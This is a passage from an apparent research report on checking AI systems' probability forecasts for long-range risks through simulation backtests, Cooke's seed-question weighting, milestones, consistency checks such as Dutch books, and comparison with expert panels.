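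When the new fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Their average error after the update, measured as (*f* − *q*)², was 0.119. Ignoring the new fact and using the frequency of similar events in the other games gave an error of 0.064, and no model did better.

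Most of the models' error probably came from misjudging the game itself rather than the effect of the condition. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the condition was revealed, and then ignored the condition, would have scored 0.015. The models had only a report on the first 60 turns, while the base rate came from complete games, and the researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings. With more reasoning, or a few finished games to read, the models might do much better.

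For causal questions, the November study used a simulated epidemic instead. Models had to predict new infections if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since it is well known that vaccines reduce infections. When there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook calculation that used the figures in their own report.

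Researchers can also use simulations to test directly whether accuracy lasts over longer periods. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast ranges of values at different points in Freeciv games. More capable models tended to be more accurate 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate 210 turns ahead (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in historical measles data between forecasts two weeks ahead and 20 weeks ahead. The more capable models extended rapid growth further, so they made larger errors when the growth stopped.

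The reversal may be less general than it first appeared. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date in a similar test on COVID-19 data, the more capable models did better again. In the November study, the more capable models also did better at every period tested in Freeciv, but the longest was 150 turns, so the study did not repeat the 210-turn test. The forecast ranges were still poorly calibrated at long periods. The true value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but at 150 turns it did so 56% of the time.

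Some evidence suggests that skill carries over from real questions to simulated ones. The models' ranking across the November simulations correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus and 0.86 with their ranking on another contest, Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with their ranking on ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may come from general ability. After adjusting for it, Lee and colleagues could not rule out a correlation of zero with any of the three. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark that uses the game Freeciv, warns that a good score does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

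### Cooke's seed questions

Engineers and regulators had to decide which experts to trust on unanswerable questions long before AI systems could give opinions. One widely used method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed and set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease. Experts answer the real questions along with seed questions from their own field, whose answers only the organisers know. Each expert's answers to the seed questions determine how much weight that expert gets on the real ones.

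For each quantity, an expert gives a median and two outer values, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lower one and a 5% chance that it lies above the upper one. These three figures create four ranges. For a calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *sᵢ* is the share that actually fell into range *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share expected, the mismatch is

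*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

If the expert is calibrated, 2*NI* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have at least this large a mismatch by chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the mismatch grows.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares an expert's answers with an even spread of probability over a scale wide enough to include everyone's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly and scores 0, while one who gives 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, scaled so that all the weights add up to 100%.

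Here are three invented experts on ransomware, each with 20 seed questions. A calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 67% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |
| C | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 32% |

Expert B gives the most precise answers, but 8 of the 20 true values fall outside ranges that should miss only two. Expert C's calibration is perfect, but the ranges are so wide that they are less informative than expert A's. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds, while information scores rarely vary by more than a factor of a few, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving precise answers. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would exclude expert B.

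The method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Researchers usually can't check this directly, because the real questions seldom get answers. Instead they hide some of the seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the weighted panel on the hidden ones. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. In 26 of the 33, the weighted panel had a better combined score than a panel with equal weights. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

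The weighted panels' advantage came from precision. On the hidden questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. The combined score multiplies the two, so the weighted panels still scored higher overall. Someone who mainly worries about overconfidence might prefer equal weights, and critics can fairly object that the test uses the same product that the method is designed to maximise.

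The decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a less favourable result in 2008. He hid one seed question at a time in 14 earlier studies, and weighting did better in nine, which would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Cooke and others replied that this procedure is biased against weighting, because removing a question shifts the weights away from the experts who had done well on it. The later evidence is stronger, but it still only shows that performance carries over from some seed questions to others, when the same organisers chose them all and all of them have answers.

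One advantage of using this method with AI systems is that they can answer thousands of seed questions, while people tire after a few dozen. This makes the calibration score much less noisy. But the system may have read the answers in training, so organisers would need questions with unpublished answers. For the hospital question, they could measure how often defined attacks succeed on several test networks, keep the results private, and ask the system to give a range for each success rate. The test networks would still have to resemble the hospital's. Lorenz and Fritz did something related with scores on cybersecurity benchmarks.

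### Milestones on the way to a distant outcome

Forecasters can also look for milestones, which are events that will resolve soon and bear on the distant outcome. Good ones are hard to find, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls the proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging calibration. It suggests that planners watch for events such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or automating more than half of AI research.

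Such milestones depend on measurements that can change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record on 62 AI systems. The evaluation group METR estimates a common measure of progress called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. When METR revised its test, the ratios between time horizons changed for seven systems measured on both versions, so that a system with eight times another's time horizon on the old version would have about twelve times on the new one. A forecast that AI will reach a certain time horizon by 2028 could therefore turn out right or wrong because the test was revised, unless the question specifies the version.

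A milestone tests only part of a long-run forecast. If *M* is the milestone and *D* the disaster, then

*P*(*D*) = *P*(*M*) × *P*(*D* given *M*) + *P*(not *M*) × *P*(*D* given not *M*).

Suppose two AI systems forecast a disaster by 2050, with automated AI research by 2030 as the milestone.

| | Chance of milestone | Disaster if milestone reached | Disaster if not | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
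| System A | 80% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| System B | 20% | 6% | 1% | 2% |

If the milestone is reached, system A's forecast of it looks four times as good as system B's. The systems should then raise their estimates of disaster to 24% and 6%. They still disagree by a factor of four, and nothing that has happened so far tests either estimate.

An analyst who had trusted both systems equally might now trust system A four times as much and raise their estimate of disaster from 11% to about 20%. This assumes the system that was right about the milestone is also more likely to be right about its consequences. Kokotajlo's predictions are a reason for caution, since he was mostly right about what AI would be able to do but mostly wrong about the politics around it.

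## What do contradictions between its answers show?

An analyst can check today whether a system's answers agree with each other, even when they are forecasts for 2050 that nobody can score yet. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance that criminals will break into a certain hospital's network this year and, in a separate conversation, a 70% chance that nobody will. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%, but the system's answers add up to 90%. At least one answer must therefore be off by 5 percentage points or more, whether or not a break-in happens.

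### Bets that lose whatever happens

Statisticians usually explain what is wrong with such answers by imagining bets. They treat each probability as the price at which the system would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a bettor can buy a ticket on a break-in for 20 cents and a ticket on no break-in for 70 cents. One of them is certain to pay, so the bettor gets $1 for 90 cents and the system loses 10 cents. The system can also lose when its probabilities add up to more than 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which a system assigns 60% and 50% to two outcomes, only one of which can happen. The bettor sells it both tickets for $1.10 and pays out $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

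Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution could fit all the answers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a Dutch book therefore shows that some of the answers are wrong, and that if there isn't one, no further test of the same answers against the rules of probability can find a fault. The answers may still be wrong, because the distribution that fits them may not match the world.

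### The main checks

In a 2024 study of consistency, Paleka and colleagues used ten checks on sets of linked questions. The table shows the main checks, with invented answers about one hospital in one year.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Break-in 20%, no break-in 70% |
| Rewording | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | "Criminals break in" 20%, "the hospital suffers a break-in" 30% |
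| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Shutdown of at least a week 15%, of at least a day 10% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Break-in 20%, power cut 30%, both 10%, at least one 50% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Break-in 20%, stolen records if there is a break-in 50%, break-in with stolen records 20% |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | Staff training 60%, break-in with training 10%, break-in without it 30%, break-in overall 30% |

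In the conditional example, the chance of a break-in with stolen records should be half of 20%, or 10%. In the total probability example, the overall chance of a break-in should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. The other four checks are variations on these, such as a conditional rule for three events instead of two.

The checks also apply to conditional forecasts whose condition may never come true, since these still have to fit the system's other answers.

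### Can the system predict its own revisions?

The total probability rule also has a version for answers that change over time. A system's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale. Suppose the system gives a 20% chance of a break-in and is about to read a security audit of the hospital. If its expected answer after reading the audit is 30%, it already has reason to answer 30%.

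The rule applies to the average revision, so the most likely revision can still be predictable. If a 20% risk of a break-in is spread evenly over the year, a month without one should lower the answer to about 18.5%. There is a 1.8% chance of a break-in during that month, which would raise the answer to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two answers still average 20%.

*Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by comparing a model's immediate answer to each question with its answer after longer reasoning or new evidence. It then fits a straight line to show how the change depends on the first answer. The line should be flat. An upward slope means that high answers tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the extra thinking mostly reinforces the model's starting point. A downward slope would also break this rule because it would mean the first answers were too extreme.

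*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested a related kind of revision by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers visible. Those answers contained no new information about the world, so the model's probabilities should not have moved in a consistent direction. They drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently. The later answers could still be incoherent in other ways, because a stable average is only a minimum requirement for coherence.

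An analyst could use the revision test on risk questions without waiting for outcomes. For example, if a system's risk estimates for a few hundred hospitals rise by 4 percentage points on average after it does more research, its first estimates were probably too low. But a system that never changes its answers also passes this test, so the analyst has to check that the system responds to evidence.

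### Measuring a contradiction

A system's answers vary slightly from run to run, so hardly any system will pass these checks exactly. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of each contradiction, mainly by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the system's answers. At fixed prices this profit would be unlimited, so they make prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *f* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it doesn't.

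For negation, let *a* be the answer to a question and *b* the answer to its opposite. The answer *b* implies a probability of 1 − *b* for the original event, so the system has in effect given two prices for the same thing. The bettor moves both to a single price between them, chosen so that the profit is the same whatever happens. That profit is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If the system gives a 50% probability that an event will happen and a 60% probability that it won't, it has given the event probabilities of both 50% and 40%. The bettor moves both to about 45%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.1065 on one trade and gains 0.1166 on the other. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.0962 and loses 0.0861. The profit is about 0.010 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more, so this pair only just fails.

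| Answer | Answer to the opposite | Implied probability | Error in the total | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 10 points | 0.010 |
| 3% | 90% | 10% | 7 points | 0.022 |
| 1% | 89% | 11% | 10 points | 0.057 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 0.9 points | 0.005 |

The pair 3% and 90% has a smaller error in its total than 50% and 60%, but its score is more than twice as high. The logarithms make the measure sensitive to ratios. An answer of 90% implies 10% for the opposite outcome, which is more than three times the stated 3%. An answer of 60% implies 40%, and the stated 50% is only a quarter more than that. Sensitivity to ratios suits risk estimates because a hospital should prepare quite differently for a 10% chance of a break-in than for a 3% chance.

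The check can still miss disagreements between very small probabilities. The last pair in the table puts the same risk at 0.1% and at 1%, a tenfold disagreement, and passes. Someone studying rare disasters should therefore also compare the two figures directly.

### Do consistent systems forecast better?

People are interested in consistency mainly because they hope it predicts accuracy. Paleka and colleagues provided the first substantial evidence that it does. They tested eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 15 forecasters. The forecasters answered 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended and by late August 2024, so the researchers could compare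 each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score.

The table shows the correlations between the two. A positive number means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
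| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The −0.36 correlation for negation could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that models which contradict themselves forecast better. With 15 forecasters, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and there were fewer than 15 here because the researchers excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%. The two conditional checks are more convincing because they correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets.

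One reason may be that the conditional checks are hard to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, rewording and total probability. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because those answers imply a 25% chance that two events both happen (50% of 50%), and the forecaster would say 50%.

General ability could also explain much of the correlation, since a better model tends to forecast better and contradict itself less. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, not consistency. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks combined. On a second measure of contradiction, which allows for noise in each answer, the combined correlations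 were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. So consistency may add something to what an ordinary benchmark shows, but 15 forecasters are too few to say how much.

The researchers also built a set of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the answers are known, they should be able to see whether the most consistent systems were also the most accurate over several years.

### Does fixing the contradictions help?

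Contradictory answers can't all be right, so Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting them would make GPT-4o-mini more accurate. Their program asked the model a question along with some linked ones, then replaced its answer with the price the imaginary bettor would have chosen. The model became more consistent on the checks the program used, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

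*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a version of a theorem that moving contradictory answers to the nearest consistent ones always improves their total Brier score, whatever the outcome. An example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why this guarantee is worth so little. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%.

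If the candidate loses, the two squared errors add up to 0.41 before the change and 0.405 after it. The change reduces the total by at least 0.005 in every other case too. But this guarantee applies only to the total, so one of the answers can still get worse. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first answer was exactly right and the change made it wrong. The rules of probability show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one to change.

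Yuan and colleagues looked for that information in the system's reasoning. They had GPT-5.1 use a search tool to answer ForecastBench questions and automatically written variations, such as the opposite of each question. They then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the linked answers and produce new probabilities. On 1,587 test questions, this cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

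| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent answers | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction and made the forecasts worse. Consistency doesn't fully explain the trained model's success, because its training directly rewarded accuracy on past questions. Still, it gained far less without access to the reasoning. This suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a sign that the system should recheck its evidence.

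### Answers that are consistent but implausible

Some answers obey every rule of probability but still make no sense together. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, gives the example of a system that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These answers pass the implication check because 7% is less than 8%. But together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 87.5% chance (7 divided by 8) that it will invade Austria. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

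FutureSearch had a reviewing model look for problems like this in the forecasts of nine AI agents on its BTF-3 backtest. The reviewer worked through the questions in date order, so that later questions couldn't influence its corrections to earlier ones. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far the reviewer moved an agent's forecasts on average. The average was 0.96 percentage points per question for the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, and 2.04 points for the worst, built on Claude Sonnet 5.

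These two agents were also the most and least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. With so few agents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97, and some were built on the same model, so they are not fully independent. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 pairs for Brier scores on 1,430 questions. The reviewer's corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four of the gains were clearly larger than chance.

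These results are promising, but they depend on the reviewing model's judgement. Recognising that the Austria forecast is absurd requires some knowledge of Russia and Austria. On harder questions, the reviewer may be replacing the agent's opinion with its own. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that agree with it will need fewer corrections and will also tend to be accurate, even if consistency is unrelated to accuracy. The improvement in Brier scores has the same problem, because adding a second good forecaster's opinion usually helps. Having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the others would test this. If it changed the forecasts just as much, the measure would mostly reflect disagreement with the reviewer.

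This matters more for unusual risks. A reviewer's common sense about invasions draws on a long history, but there is much less history for an AI disaster by 2050. If the agent and the reviewer had learned the same mistaken view from the same sources, the reviewer would not change the forecast.

### Evidence from newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, needed no reviewer because they used only the rules of probability, and they tested all the rules at once. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges form 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation, for 100 pairs of stock and date. A program then found the most profitable Dutch book against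 each set of answers.

In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, although the separate figures add up to 78.33%. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents by betting a third of a dollar on each of the three events. This profit is also the smallest error that could account for the contradiction, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong by about 1.1 percentage points or more.

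The average profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. So in a typical set of 14 answers from the Mistral model, at least one was wrong by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores were much closer, between 0.197 and 0.216. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91.

This correlation is higher than the overall correlations that Paleka and colleagues and FutureSearch found, but it comes from an unusual task. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so a model can do about as well as possible by giving sensible base rates. The hospital question requires more judgement. Some of the models may also have learned the actual returns in training. But general ability can't easily explain the whole result, because GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than much newer and more capable models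 such as Claude Fable 5.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that small changes to the prompt could greatly increase GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. Adding a remark such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased them by up to ten times. Even mentioning having had coffee that morning increased them. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Suggesting 70% probably shifts the answers to a question and its opposite in the same direction, so they no longer add up to 100%. People asking a system about risk would therefore do better to leave their own guess out of the question.

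The contradictions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions at once. Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested three models on 30 sets of linked questions from ForecastBench, ten for each of three rules. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had contradictions in more than half of the sets. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 in one. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so asking everything in one conversation mostly tests its arithmetic. To find out whether it has a stable view of the subject, the analyst has to ask the questions separately.

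Andrews and Sarkar's method works at any distance in time. When they asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 cents, about four times the figure for the next day. The contradictions did not grow between two years and ten, but this is little evidence of accuracy that far ahead, which nobody could measure.

### Can a contradiction flag a single bad answer?

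A correlation across models helps an analyst choose between systems, but it doesn't show which of a system's answers to doubt. Potash tested this directly, using puzzles with answers that he could calculate. In one, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge from each one's record which kind it is. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together by the total probability rule:

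0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent of the seven models. Its gap was about 4.5 times that of GPT-6.1 Sol in log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent.

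Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. These checks may therefore no longer separate the best models, although they still catch weaker ones. Like many risk estimates, the harder puzzles required a model to judge something it had not been told, such as whether a newspaper was careful.

Some of the gaps arose because the models gave different answers when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After Potash allowed for the effect of rewording, the gap was 0.11 for GLM, small enough to be due to chance, but 0.28 for Gemini (on a slightly different set of puzzles, and with more weight on large gaps). Averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

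Within each model, large gaps were a sign of wrong answers. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly unavoidable, since two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful because an analyst can measure it without knowing the answer.

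A small gap was less informative, because even direct answers that agreed with the model's other answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%. A large gap also didn't show which estimate to use. The estimate calculated from parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, although people often assume that breaking a question into parts gives a better answer.

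### Consistent about the wrong world

A system's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book is possible against this forecaster. A more realistic case is a system that wrongly assumes criminals won't use AI. It might give a 2% chance of a break-in, a 50% chance of stolen records if there is one, and a 1% chance of both. If the true figures are 20%, 50% and 10%, two of the three answers are ten times too low, even though all three are consistent with each other.

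FutureSearch argues that this kind of error is hard to produce, because each forecast has to be reasonable on its own and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated way. But one mistaken assumption is enough to coordinate them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave low probabilities to four different AI achievements, and all four happened. The forecasts were consistent with slower AI progress than actually occurred, so a consistency check would not have flagged them. This is a serious weakness for risk questions, because the most important assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve, affect nearly every answer.

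### Training a system to pass

Consistency is better evidence when it is a by-product of understanding the subject. Training on outcomes can produce consistency in this way. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast. Although the training did not target consistency, contradictions fell by 15% overall on the checks from Paleka and colleagues. They fell by 75% on the check for "and" questions but rose by 46% on the check for negation. So a system can become a better forecaster while doing worse on one of the simplest checks.

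Developers can also train a model on the checks themselves, and a high score then means less. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. Contradictions between answers to a question and its opposite fell about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the model gave uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, contradictions almost disappeared, but most of its answers were also close to certain. Near-certainty makes it easy to be consistent, since 0% and 100% always add up to 100%, but it is dangerous in a system that estimates risk.

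The same concern would apply to Scientist AI if anyone builds it. Its training is meant to penalise inconsistent probabilities, so a trained Predictor should do well on Potash's puzzles. That would show the training had worked on this point, but it would be weaker evidence of accuracy than the same result from a model without such training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary invent new checks that a system is likely to fail, which would at least make the test harder to learn in advance.

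### From a ranking to a number

Suppose the most consistent of nine systems gives a 20% chance that the attack on the hospital will succeed. Its rank is a reason to prefer it to the other eight, but all nine could be far from the true rate. Contradictions can prove that an answer is wrong by at least a certain amount, but even perfect consistency doesn't prove any upper limit on the error. FutureSearch considers consistency the best available guide to which agents to trust on distant questions, but would not put that kind of trust in any single number.

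An analyst can still check the 20% for contradictions by asking the system, in separate conversations, for the chance that the attackers get a working password and the chances that the attack succeeds with and without one. If those answers imply 45%, at least one of the system's answers is wrong, and the reasoning behind each may show which. If they imply 20% again, the analyst has found no contradiction, but the actual success rate could still be 5% or 50%.

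## What does agreement with experts or other forecasters show?

An analyst who finds no contradictions in a system's answers can still compare them with human estimates. Suppose the system gives the hospital attack a 20% chance of success, and the median estimate from a panel of security specialists is the same. This agreement is reassuring only if the specialists know something about how often such attacks succeed and the system reached its answer independently. A system that repeats what specialists have written will agree with them whether they are right or wrong.

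### Why independence matters

Suppose a reliable system would come within a few points of the panel's estimate 60% of the time, and an unreliable system that works independently of the specialists would do so 10% of the time. If the analyst starts with a 50% probability that the system is reliable, agreement raises it to 86%. But an unreliable system that can repeat the specialists' published views might agree with them 55% of the time, in which case agreement raises the probability only to 52%.

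Language models learn from a great deal of expert writing, so a model that agrees with experts may be repeating what they wrote. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models' answers with the votes of panels of leading economists on 885 statements about economics from 2011 to early 2026. The closest match, Gemini 3.0 Flash, picked the economists' most common answer 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of that answer on a five-point scale 97% of the time.

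The models agreed with the economists less often on recent statements. Most of this decline disappeared after adjustment for how divided and uncertain the economists were. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training data. The pattern is weak evidence of copying, though, because an independent economist would also match the most common answer less often when the panel was split.

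A sharper test, as with backtests, is to look for a jump in error at a model's training cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped there (p = 0.028), which suggests that it had been relying on opinions from its training data, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not. Both models are old, and Gürdal and Torul ran most of the 15 models without extended reasoning, so current systems may behave differently.

The models also reported higher confidence than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4, although it matched the economists least often. A system can therefore reach the same conclusions as experts while expressing less uncertainty about them.

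The analyst can make the comparison more independent by collecting the specialists' estimates privately after the system's training has ended, so that the system can't have read the panel's 20%. But the system has probably read the same reports on ransomware as the specialists, and a mistake in those reports could lead both to the same wrong number. Disagreement may be more useful than agreement, because copying can't explain it and the analyst can ask both sides for their reasons.

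### How many opinions are there?

If nine AI systems all give answers close to 20%, their answers may be better evidence than one answer alone, but how much better depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes. The formula for questions with a shared cause applies here too. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of *r*, *n* equally good systems provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, nine systems are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand systems to about 1.7. Adding one equally good opinion whose errors were unrelated to those of the nine systems would help far more, raising the total from 1.6 to 2.6 if the analyst weighted it properly.

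Correlated errors also make the systems look more trustworthy than they are. If each system is typically off by 10 percentage points and the correlation is 0.6, their answers will differ from their average by only about 6 points. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would calculate a standard error of about 2 points for the average, when the true figure is about 8.

Nobody knows the correlation for the hospital question, since measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. It is probably high, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Gürdal and Torul describe the models they studied, from five companies, as converging on a narrow "Silicon Consensus". Researchers could estimate the correlation on questions with known answers, but it might be higher for risks that only a few reports in the training text cover.

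Human experts aren't fully independent either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general outlook on danger may explain this pattern better than separate evidence about each risk.

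### Two panels that seem to disagree

Two large surveys published in 2026 show how hard it can be to say what experts think. The median estimate of a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 comes from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described it. The experts also gave a median one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 16% chance of the event by 2031.

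Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which panelists revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing an anonymous summary of the others' answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so one panel seems to have given a much larger disaster a higher probability than the other gave to a smaller one.

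| | LEAP, ninth wave | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Harm | One AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
| Period | To the end of 2050, with a separate question on timing | Five years, to late 2030 |
| Policy assumption | None stated | No additional measures against AI risks |
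| Form of answer | A probability | 100 points divided among five levels of harm |
| Reported figure | Median | Mean |

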